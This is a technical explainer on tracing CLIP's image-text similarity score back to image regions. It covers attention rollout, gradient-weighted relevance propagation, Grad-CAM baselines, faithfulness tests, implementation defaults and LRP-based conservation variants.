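# Relevance propagation and head-wise decomposition of CLIP image-text scores

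## How CLIP scores an image against a text, and what a map of the score can claim

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Given an image and a piece of text, a CLIP model returns one score for how well they match. People use this score to label photographs, search video by phrase and guide image generators, but it doesn't show which part of the image produced it. Two families of methods try to trace the score back to regions of the image. Attention-relevance methods weight the network's internal attention maps by gradients of the score and propagate them through the layers to produce a heatmap called a relevance map. Additive decompositions write the network's summary of the image as a sum of many small vectors, each belonging to one layer, one attention head and one square of the image, and compare those vectors with the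 text.

### Two encoders and one number

A CLIP model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, the embedding, and both embeddings lie in one joint space, so that a picture and a sentence become directly comparable. If $e$ is the image embedding and $t$ the text embedding, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e \cdot t}{\|e\|\,\|t\|}$$

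Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to predicting only which text as a whole goes with which image. Each training step scores every image against every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations. The loss is called "contrastive" because it pushes up the scores of the true pairs and pushes down all the others. No annotation links a word to a part of the image; a caption such as "a boat on a lake" is paired with the whole photograph. Anything in the photograph that helps to distinguish this caption from the others in the batch therefore lowers the loss.

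The same score allows zero-shot classification, which is classification without labeled examples. A user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a boat", and picks the class whose caption scores highest against the image. The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, a network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labeled images. Radford and colleagues point out that the caption embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier whose input is the normalized image embedding.

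CLIP multiplies the scores by a learned factor of at most 100 and applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities. At that maximum, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. Small differences between scores can therefore decide which caption the model favors, but a heatmap of one score explains only that score. It may highlight a region that raises the scores of all the candidate captions equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

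### Inside the image encoder

CLIP's image encoders are either convolutional networks (ResNets) or vision transformers, and the methods that trace the score through attention were made for transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. CLIP's version differs only in small details.

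ViT-B/16, one of the CLIP models, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 square patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The word "patch" commonly refers to both the square and the token that starts from it. An additional class token starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers.

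Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$\hat Z^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat Z^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat Z^{l}))$$

Here $Z^{l}$ holds the 197 vectors after layer $l$, and LN is layer normalization, which gives each vector a standard mean and spread before the block processes it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After 12 layers, the class token's vector equals its starting vector plus 24 updates, 12 from attention and 12 from MLPs, and an additive decomposition starts from this sum.

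The MLP works on every token separately, so only attention moves information from one place in the image to another. Each attention block in ViT-B/16 has 12 heads that run in parallel. In the notation of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, and leaving out bias terms, one head adds to the class token the vector

$$\sum_{i=0}^{196} \alpha_i \, W_{VO}\, z_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

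where $z_i$ is the normalized vector of token $i$, with the class token itself as number 0. The head computes a query $q$ from the class token and a key $k_i$ from every token, and their inner products determine the attention weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive and sum to one. A weight sets how much the class token takes from token $i$. The value-to-output matrix $W_{VO}$, different in every head, sets what it takes. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the class token has 144 such sets of weights, and one can lay out each of them over the image as a 14-by-14 attention map.

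At the end, the network normalizes the class token's vector and multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$ to get an image embedding of 512 numbers, $e = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_{\mathrm{cls}})$. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Grad-ECLIP* that the score does not use the final vectors of the 196 patches. A patch can affect the score only through information the class token receives from it, directly or through other patches, in the 12 attention blocks.

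The text encoder is also a transformer. It takes the final vector at the end-of-text token, normalizes it and projects it into the joint space. Unlike some vision-language models, CLIP has no cross-attention, so image tokens and text tokens never attend to each other. Chen, Li and colleagues say in *gScoreCAM* that CLIP lacks cross-attention because it would prevent users from computing embeddings once and storing them, and would slow down retrieval.

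For a given image, then, every attention weight and every vector inside the image encoder is the same whatever the caption. The text enters only at the last step, as a direction in the joint space, $\hat t = t/\|t\|$. With $\hat e = e/\|e\|$, the gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e} = \frac{1}{\|e\|}\left(\hat t - s\,\hat e\right)$$

and whatever is specific to the text in a heatmap has to come from $\hat t$. An attention map taken straight from the network looks identical for "dog" and for "frisbee". To tell them apart, a method can send this gradient back through the layers, as attention-relevance methods do, or take inner products between $\hat t$ and vectors from inside the encoder, as decompositions do.

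### Grad-CAM, and what changes in a transformer

An older and simpler kind of heatmap, the gradient-weighted activation map, is the usual point of comparison for both families. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed its best-known form for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each of them a coarse grid $A^k$ that records how strongly one feature responds at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a score $y$ with respect to every cell of a channel, averages it over the $Z$ cells to get one weight for the channel, and adds up the weighted channels:

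$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves the regions whose features raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between abstract features and spatial detail. Since $y$ can be any differentiable quantity, CLIP's similarity score can be used as $y$ without changing the method.

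A vision transformer has no convolutional channels to weight, so researchers have used two substitutes. The simpler one treats the 768 coordinates of the patch tokens as channels. Chen and colleagues do this for ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with larger patches, by dropping the class token and reshaping the remaining 49 vectors into a 7-by-7 grid. They must use the second-to-last layer because the gradient at every patch is zero in the last layer.

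Attention maps are the other substitute. Each layer of ViT-B/16 supplies 12 of them for the class token, one per head. The gradient at a patch measures how the score would change if the head gave that patch slightly more weight. The attention weights record how much a head takes from a patch but not what the patch contains, so the connection to the text has to come from the gradient. Zhao and colleagues add that attention maps in CLIP are typically very sparse. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, applies weights to the value vectors, which are the content that an attention block passes on, and uses a loosened version of the attention weights.

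Grid positions in both tokens and attention maps correspond less closely to parts of the image than they do in a convolutional network. A convolution preserves the image's layout because it computes each output from a small neighborhood. In a transformer, any token can draw on the whole image from the first attention block onward.

### Evidence for the score, or the place of the object

A viewer may take the bright area of a heatmap to be the evidence the model used or the location of the named object. Faithfulness is how well a map ranks regions by their actual effect on the model's score. Localization is how well the map coincides with the object named in the text, whether or not the model used it. In research on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes a related distinction between faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning,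 and plausibility, how convincing it is to people. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A heatmap that neatly covers a boat is very plausible, even if the model did not rely on the boat.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics of local image features over the whole picture and feeds them to a linear classifier. Their average precision on "boat" was fairly close, at 77.20% for the deep network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector model. They then drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backward through a model and divides it among the inputs. Most of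 the relevance fell on the boat for the deep network and on the water below it for the Fisher vector model. Heatmaps averaged over many boat photographs showed the same pattern.

If a model recognizes a boat by the water, a map that highlights the water is faithful to the model. That map would fail a comparison with the boat's outline, even though a map that passed by highlighting the boat would misrepresent the model.

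The evidence that this classifier used the water is itself a heatmap, so the argument would be circular without other support. Bach and colleagues did check their Fisher vector maps by disturbing regions with noise in order of relevance, and found this order more informative than a random one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives cleaner evidence from a Fisher vector classifier trained on the same photographs. The classifier's relevance for "horse" was concentrated on a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the horse score considerably, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

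Neither classifier is CLIP, so these cases do not establish how CLIP scores images of boats. CLIP could still learn the same shortcut in training, because boats in photographs usually have water around them and the loss does not distinguish the boat from the water.

The opposite failure occurs too. A patch-state map projects each patch's own final vector into the joint space and compares it with the text, so it displays vectors that never enter the score. It could trace an object's outline perfectly and still be no account of how CLIP arrived at its number. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection against similarity maps that use only the forward pass. (In unmodified CLIP such maps have a further oddity, in that background patches often match the text better than the object does.)

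### How researchers test the maps

The usual tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the model's output. If the map is good, the output drops early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues plotted the probability of a class, whereas Zhao and colleagues plot CLIP's image-text similarity.

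Localization tests need human annotations. The pointing test, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), counts a hit when the brightest point of the map lies on the named object and reports the share of hits. A segmentation test splits the map into foreground and background at a threshold and compares the foreground with the object's annotated outline, often by intersection over union (the area the two share divided by the area they cover together). Chen and colleagues use a coarser variant, in which they draw the tightest box around the largest bright area. In scenes with many objects, they count a success when the box's intersection over union with the annotated box is at least 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues regard all such scores as only a proxy, since a map would lose points for correctly showing that a model answered "car" because of the road.

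Deletion and insertion are also imperfect tests, because removing pixels produces images unlike any photograph and the alteration can itself act as evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which may lead a classifier to predict "balloon". They therefore start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, they fill the removed regions with a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often recover the content of a small blurred region.

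*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for preferring deletion because it starts from the original image and tests the model near it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far away. This advantage shrinks as deletion removes more of the image. The paper also found, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a small convolutional network, that insertion favors spread-out maps, which bring in secondary evidence early, while deletion favors sharp ones. A method can therefore rank high on one test and low on the other because of how spread out its maps are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about language models, treats this as a general problem in the field: nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, each test of faithfulness rests on its own assumptions, and results can differ between tasks and models.

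## Propagating relevance through attention layers with gradients

In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the class token's attention weights show how much information it takes from each of the 196 patch tokens. By then the patch tokens have exchanged information for 11 layers, so one that began as a patch of grass may carry a lot of information about the dog next to it. To get back to the original image patches, a method has to follow the attention weights down through the layers. Researchers first did this with attention rollout, which doesn't use gradients. Rollout's main defect is that it cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, and the relevance map came out of an attempt to fix this.

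### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed rollout for language models. They read an attention weight as the proportion of information that one token passes to another. A path from an input token to the class token crosses one weight in each layer, so they multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths. Multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers does both at once. Each block also adds its update to what a token already holds, and they account for this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

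$$\hat A^{l} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l}_{h} + \frac{1}{2}\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

Here $A^{l}_{h}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, and its row $i$ holds token $i$'s attention weights over all tokens. The relevance map is the class token's row of the final product.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" symbol and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Averaged over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these importance scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller on a pretrained model for classifying the sentiment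 of sentences, where the correlation with input gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. They also proposed attention flow, which solves a maximum-flow problem on the same graph. It did about as well as rollout, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

Rollout mixes attention and identity equally by convention, regardless of the actual sizes of the update and the token's vector. It also omits the value-to-output matrices and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets the product as a description of propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the network's hidden states.

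The same attention weight can accompany evidence for or against an answer, as one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples shows. In a sentence with a missing verb, the singular subject "article" supports the correct singular verb, while the plural noun "systems", which is closer to the gap, favors the wrong answer. The model answered correctly, but rollout gave relatively high weights to both words. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) similarly observes that rollout in vision transformers estimates what each token contributes to the class token regardless of which class scores highest.

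For CLIP the defect is total. Its attention weights are the same whatever the caption, so rollout produces only one map per image.

Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradients at the end of their paper. *SkipPLUS* (2024) points out that rollout's multiplication can combine any set of layer-by-layer matrices of token-to-token attributions, so it also works with gradient-adjusted weights. Some later variants, such as *GMAR* (2025), use gradients to weight whole heads. For CLIP, people usually use a method that weights each attention link separately.

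### Weighting attention by its gradient

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses a relevance matrix $R$, whose entry $R_{ij}$ measures how relevant input token $j$ is to the current state of token $i$. $R$ starts as the identity because no token contains information from another before the first attention layer.

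The method needs one forward pass to compute the score $y$ and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight. In each layer, it multiplies each head's attention matrix by the gradient entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar A^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{l}_{h}}\odot A^{l}_{h}\right)^{+}$$

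A Taylor expansion, which *LeGrad* (2025) uses to justify a related method, explains why the product is a sensible quantity. For a small change $\Delta A$ in one attention matrix,

$$y(A+\Delta A) \approx y(A) + \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij}$$

Setting one weight $A_{ij}$ to zero means $\Delta A_{ij} = -A_{ij}$, so the score falls by about $A_{ij}\,\partial y/\partial A_{ij}$. This product roughly estimates how much the link from token $j$ to token $i$ contributed to the score. It is positive if the link raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The estimate assumes that the other weights stay fixed, but in a real attention head the weights sum to one, so any weight taken from token $j$ would go to other tokens.

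The gradient also corrects for differences between heads. Chefer and colleagues object to rollout's plain average because earlier work found that heads differ greatly in importance. In their gradient-weighted average, a head whose attention hardly affects the score adds very little.

The layer then updates the relevance matrix:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{l} R$$

The first term keeps the relevance each token already had, just as the residual connection keeps the token's vector. The second term adds to token $i$ a share of the relevance of every token it attended to. If the class token attends to the dog token, it receives a share of the relevance the dog token accumulated in earlier layers. The updates run from the first layer to the last. The image map is the class token's row of the final $R$, without the class token's own entry, arranged on the patch grid and enlarged to the size of the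 image.

For a network of two layers, the updates multiply out to

$$R = (I+\bar A^{2})(I+\bar A^{1}) = I + \bar A^{1} + \bar A^{2} + \bar A^{2}\bar A^{1}$$

The last term collects the routes that follow an attention link in both layers. It follows the logic of rollout, but it is a heuristic for explaining the score, because the gradient for a link in the first layer already includes the effect of everything between that link and the output. Multiplying by $\bar A^{2}$ therefore counts the second layer again. The entries of $R$ don't add up to the score, and Chefer and colleagues don't claim that they do. They defend the update by arguing that it tracks how attention mixes the tokens. Their earlier method, based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), used relevance values in place of the raw attention weights, which requires a custom implementation of every layer in the network. The newer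 rule needs only the attention matrices and their gradients.

### A worked example with two heads

In this example, an image has two patches, a dog and some grass, the caption is "a dog", and the final attention layer has two heads. The entries below give the class token's attention weights and the gradients of the score, in the order class token, dog, grass.

| | Attention | Gradient | Product |
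|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.30, −0.10) |
| Head 2 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0.02, 0.14) |

The raw attention averaged over the heads is 0.40 for the dog and 0.45 for the grass. Rollout would rank the grass first for any caption.

The gradient rule sets head 1's −0.10 for the grass to zero before averaging. The dog gets (0.30 + 0.02)/2 = 0.16 and the grass gets (0 + 0.14)/2 = 0.07, so the map now gives the dog more than twice as much relevance as the grass.

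Without the clamping, the grass would get (−0.10 + 0.14)/2 = 0.02, because head 1's contribution against "a dog" nearly cancels head 2's contribution in its favor. Chefer and colleagues criticize rollout for letting relevance accumulate where positive and negative contributions should cancel. Their own rule also prevents this cancellation, because it discards the negative contributions. If head 1's gradient at the grass were −1, the unclamped average would be −0.03, so the grass would lower the score on balance, but the map would still show 0.07. A bright patch in a relevance map shows that at least one head made a positive contribution there, but the patch's net effect may be close to zero or negative.

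Grad-CAM gives a different result on the same numbers because it averages the gradient over positions to get one weight per head. Head 1 distinguishes the two patches, but its gradients average to 0, so it contributes nothing to the map. Head 2's gradients average 0.15, so the map is 0.15 times head 2's attention, or 0.03 for the dog and 0.105 for the grass.

Now suppose that an earlier layer had given the dog token a relevance of 0.5 from the grass, perhaps because the dog token had attended to its surroundings. The class token inherits part of this through the dog:

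$$R_{\text{cls, grass}} = \underbrace{0.07 \times 1}_{\text{from the grass token}} + \underbrace{0.16 \times 0.5}_{\text{by way of the dog token}} = 0.15$$

The dog's relevance stays at 0.16. The dog scores clearly higher in a map that uses only the last layer, but the scores are almost equal when the map includes the earlier layer.

This second map also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying the score by 10 changes nothing about the model or the image, but it makes every gradient 10 times larger. The dog rises to 1.6. The grass rises to 0.7 + 1.6 × 5 = 8.7 and is now much higher than the dog, because the route through two layers contains two gradients and grows by a factor of 100. A map from one layer doesn't have this problem, since all its entries grow by the same factor.

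With CLIP, a user can explain either the cosine or the logit, which is the cosine multiplied by a learned factor of at most 100. *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), a walk-through of the method on CLIP, takes the gradient of a logit of 22.7 for the text "a bald man". At a factor of 100, the corresponding cosine would be about 0.23. The cosine and the logit give the same ranking of patches if the method uses only one layer, but can give different rankings if it uses several.

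### The rules for two modalities, and why CLIP needs only one

Chefer and colleagues designed their method for models with co-attention, in which text and image tokens attend to each other. For these models, they keep four relevance matrices. $R^{tt}$ relates text tokens to each other, $R^{ii}$ relates image tokens to each other, and both start as the identity matrix. $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ relate each modality to the other and start at zero.

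When text tokens attend to one another, the method updates $R^{tt}$ as above and applies the same rule to $R^{ti}$, because a text token that has already taken something from the image passes it on. When text tokens attend to image tokens, two further rules apply:

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A\,R^{it}$$

The first connects words with image regions and accounts for what each had absorbed from its own modality. The second covers text information that had passed into the image tokens and now returns. The bars on $\bar R^{tt}$ and $\bar R^{ii}$ mark a normalization that subtracts the identity, rescales each row of the remainder to sum to one and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues normalize because multiplying by gradients tends to make the accumulated part small, and they want a token's own content and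 its context to count equally.

CLIP has no attention between text and image, so these two rules have no $\bar A$ to use. $R^{ti}$ starts at zero and stays there, because the self-attention rule only adds multiples of zero to it. Only the update $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$ remains, and it runs once through the image encoder and once through the text encoder, with gradients of the same score. The normalization also drops out, so nothing corrects the dependence on units.

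The image map is again the class token's row, and the text map is the end-of-text token's row. Towhee (2022), an open-source library with a version of the method for CLIP, removes the start and end markers from the text row and rescales the rest to sum to one, so its text map shows each word piece's share of the total.

The image map applies to the whole caption and the text map to the whole image, so neither links a word to a patch. For "a dog on the grass", the matrix that could connect "grass" with the lower half of the picture is all zeros. A demo on Hugging Face works around this by splitting the caption into noun phrases and running the method again with each phrase as the entire text. This produces a map for "the grass", but the map explains the score for that phrase rather than for the caption the user entered.

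### The original tests

Chefer and colleagues ran their experiments on four other models. LXMERT and VisualBERT answer questions about images. LXMERT uses co-attention, while VisualBERT puts text and image tokens into one sequence and uses only self-attention. DETR detects objects, and ViT-Base is a vision transformer that classifies images.

For the first two, they drew 10,000 random samples from the validation set of a visual question answering benchmark, removed tokens step by step in order of their relevance in the map, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. Positive perturbation removes the most relevant tokens first, like the deletion test, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. Negative perturbation removes the least relevant tokens first, so a larger area is better. They ran the same two tests on ViT-Base with the ImageNet validation set. Their Grad-CAM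 baseline applies Grad-CAM to the heads of the last attention layer, as in the worked example.

| Method | LXMERT, image tokens (neg. / pos.) | VisualBERT, image tokens (neg. / pos.) | ViT-Base, predicted class (neg. / pos.) | DETR masks (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-attention rule | 63.24 / 51.10 | 68.40 / 49.90 | 54.61 / 17.32 | 13.1 |
| Earlier LRP-based method | 61.46 / 52.75 | 68.19 / 49.39 | 54.16 / 17.03 | 7.2 |
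| Last-layer attention, no gradient | 61.34 / 54.17 | 67.68 / 50.85 | 45.55 / 23.99 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 60.08 / 59.21 | 65.89 / 63 | 41.52 / 34.06 | 2.3 |
| Attention rollout | 58.64 / 57.23 | 67.44 / 58.41 | 53.10 / 20.05 | 0.1 |

On LXMERT's image tokens, the new rule scores best in both tests. The range of scores is narrow because LXMERT can often guess the answer from the question alone, which keeps its accuracy well above zero even when the whole image is removed. Chefer and colleagues attribute the lead over their earlier method to the co-attention rules, and the results on text tokens support this. The self-attention rule mostly determines relevance for text tokens, and the two methods score almost the same on them, at 48.70 against 48.24 for negative perturbation and 21.61 against 21.68 for positive. CLIP has no co-attention, so it cannot benefit from the co-attention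 rules.

VisualBERT and ViT-Base are closer to CLIP because they use only self-attention. On both models, the new rule and its LRP-based predecessor score within about half a point of each other on the image, with the predecessor slightly better at positive perturbation. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary, which seems fair, since the new rule is about as good here and much easier to implement.

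On ViT-Base, relevance propagation beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin, with 54.61 against 41.52 and 17.32 against 34.06. Rollout, which ignores the class entirely, achieves most of the same improvement, with 53.10 and 20.05. This is probably because ImageNet photographs tend to show one main object, so a map that finds that object will do well whatever the class. The Grad-CAM baseline was also weak, scoring below the last layer's raw attention, which uses no gradient.

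Chefer and colleagues offer some evidence that their maps respond to the class. When they took the gradient of the correct class instead of the predicted class, negative perturbation improved from 54.61 to 55.67 and positive perturbation from 17.32 to 16.72. A small average change is to be expected, because the two classes differ only on images that the model got wrong. Still, this result is weak support for using the method on CLIP, where users often want to compare maps for several texts on one crowded image.

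The DETR experiment measured how well each method localizes objects, using a model that had learned only to draw boxes around them. Chefer and colleagues turned each method's map for a detected object into a segmentation mask with an automatic threshold, then compared the masks with human outlines on the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. The new rule's average precision was 13.1, nearly double that of the next best method, but all the masks were poor in absolute terms. The benchmark normally requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the outline, and Chefer and colleagues lowered this to 0.2 and left out small objects. They explain in a footnote that under a stricter threshold the baselines would score only slightly above chance, and their own method two to three times better than chance. DETR's decoder also attends to the encoded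 image through co-attention, so the result depends on rules that CLIP does not use.

Three ablations, each removing one component, show which parts of the method matter. Dropping the normalization lowered the average precision on DETR from 13.1 to 11.7, and simplifying the co-attention rule lowered it to 11.5. On LXMERT's image tokens, these changes worsened negative perturbation by up to about a point and slightly improved positive perturbation. The third ablation replaced $R + \bar A R$ with $\bar A R$, so that each layer overwrote the accumulated relevance instead of adding to it. The average precision on DETR fell to 0.1. On LXMERT's image tokens, the areas for negative and positive perturbation became 60.41 and 60.40, so removing the "most relevant" tokens first did no more damage than removing them last. Adding relevance up across layers was thus essential on the models tested.

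### The CLIP notebook and its starting layer

The paper mentions CLIP in its opening paragraph as a sign of where computer vision may be heading, but none of its experiments uses CLIP. A notebook in the paper's code repository extends the method to CLIP. The repository's description, as copied on the open-source software catalog Ecosyste.ms, lists this notebook separately from those for LXMERT, DETR and ViT. The description's instructions for reproducing results cover only VisualBERT, LXMERT and DETR.

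Towhee names this repository as the source of its own version. Its code has a parameter for the layer at which the accumulation starts, with a default of 11 for both encoders. The code numbers layers from 0 and skips every layer below the starting one. Like the image encoder of ViT-B/16, CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers by default, according to the documentation at Hugging Face. The loop therefore runs exactly once, on the last layer, and

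$$R = I + \bar A^{12}$$

Nothing propagates across layers. The image map is just the class token's row of $\bar A^{12}$, which is attention times gradient in the last layer, clamped and averaged over the heads. In the worked example this is the map with 0.16 for the dog and 0.07 for the grass, and the 0.15 never arises. (Before clamping, and leaving aside the last MLP and the final normalization, these products are what each patch adds directly to the score in that layer.)

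Other implementations also use the last layer by default. Three students at the University of Amsterdam built a public demo of the method on CLIP in 2022, and the version on Hugging Face that splits captions into noun phrases credits their work. Its "Vision start layer" slider runs from 0 to 11 and is preset to 11, the last layer. If the user switches to ViT-L/14, a CLIP model with 24 layers, the slider moves to 23, again the last layer. The description of one copy of the demo on Hugging Face uses the name "Gradient-weighted Attention Rollout" for the method, though the preset value involves no rollout. The 2022 walk-through also selects only the last layer.

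A script for ViT-B/32 on Hugging Face instead applies the same update rule at every layer, with no option to set a starting layer. Two people can therefore both report using the method of Chefer and colleagues on CLIP but have maps that differ by 11 layers of propagation. A published comparison that includes the method is hard to interpret unless it gives the starting layer.

Towhee's code does not explain why it uses only the last layer by default. The dependence on units might be part of the reason, because the code takes gradients of the logit, and a factor of up to 100 gives routes through several layers far more weight than they would have with the cosine. Abnar and Zuidema invented rollout because tokens in higher layers have mixed with one another and no longer stand for single inputs. A map from the last layer alone does not account for this mixing. It assigns everything the class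 token took from a patch token to that token's original square, regardless of where the token got its content. The ablation above found that accumulation is essential, but this is not evidence for or against Towhee's default, since with a single layer $\bar A R$ and $R + \bar A R$ give the same map.

After computing the relevance of each patch, the script rescales the map so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It does this separately for each text, such as "an elephant" and "a zebra" on the same picture. Even a text that matches nothing in the image will therefore get a map with a fully bright peak, and the viewer cannot tell whether the original relevance was large or tiny.

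In a 2022 study of CLIP heatmaps, Chen and colleagues judged that existing visualization methods for vision transformers either did not apply to CLIP's transformers or performed poorly on them, and used CLIP's convolutional models instead.

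## Variants that conserve relevance or read every layer

The entries of a relevance map don't add up to the similarity score, and in a map that covers several layers, their ranking can depend on the score's units. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues used on the boat photographs, avoids both problems in principle. It starts from the score and divides it among the inputs of one layer after another, so that the relevances in every layer sum to the score. Three operations in transformers break this conservation, and several methods aim to restore it. LeGrad instead reads a separate map from every layer, without conserving a total.

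### The basic rule

Take a unit in a linear layer whose output is $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$. If later layers have assigned it the relevance $R_j$, LRP passes this back to the inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the division from failing when $z_j$ is close to zero. For a function with one input and one output, such as a ReLU, the input receives all the relevance.

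Suppose a unit adds two inputs, a dog feature that contributes 0.6 and a grass feature that contributes −0.2, so its output is 0.4. If the unit's relevance is also 0.4, the dog feature gets 0.6 and the grass feature gets −0.2. If its relevance is 0.8, they get 1.2 and −0.4. The inputs' relevances always add up to the unit's relevance, and evidence against the text keeps its minus sign.

If the unit has a bias of 0.1, its output and its relevance both become 0.5. The dog still gets 0.6 and the grass −0.2, which leaves 0.1 for the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats a bias as one more input and counts its share as preserved. But a bias doesn't belong to any image patch, so the total of a patch heatmap will differ from the score by the biases' total share.

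In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that in such networks these products and the corresponding products for the biases sum exactly to the output.

### Where transformers break the rule

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the image. For example, a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.5 give a product of 0.3. If the propagation rule treats the value as fixed, the weight gets the full 0.3 of relevance, and the value gets it if the weight is treated as fixed. Doing both doubles the total relevance to 0.6, and the same doubling occurs in every attention layer.

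Layer normalization has the opposite effect. Without its learned scale and shift, it turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Because stretching the input doesn't change the output, the products of input and gradient sum to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the two components that break conservation. According to Achtibat and colleagues, that paper's analysis implies that a straightforward linear approximation of layer normalization loses over 99% of the relevance at the usual settings.

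The softmax that produces the attention weights outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. Some earlier LRP variants assigned the relevance of this part to the inputs anyway, to conserve total relevance. An input of zero could then receive relevance, and the next step of the rule would divide by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such variants on the language model LLaMA 2, the relevances ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With their own rule, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

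### The first version for vision transformers

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, CVPR 2021) presents the LRP-based predecessor of the gradient-times-attention rule. The method starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class, so the total it preserves is 1 regardless of the score. In linear layers, it passes relevance only to inputs with a positive contribution, so in the example above the dog would receive all the relevance and the grass none.

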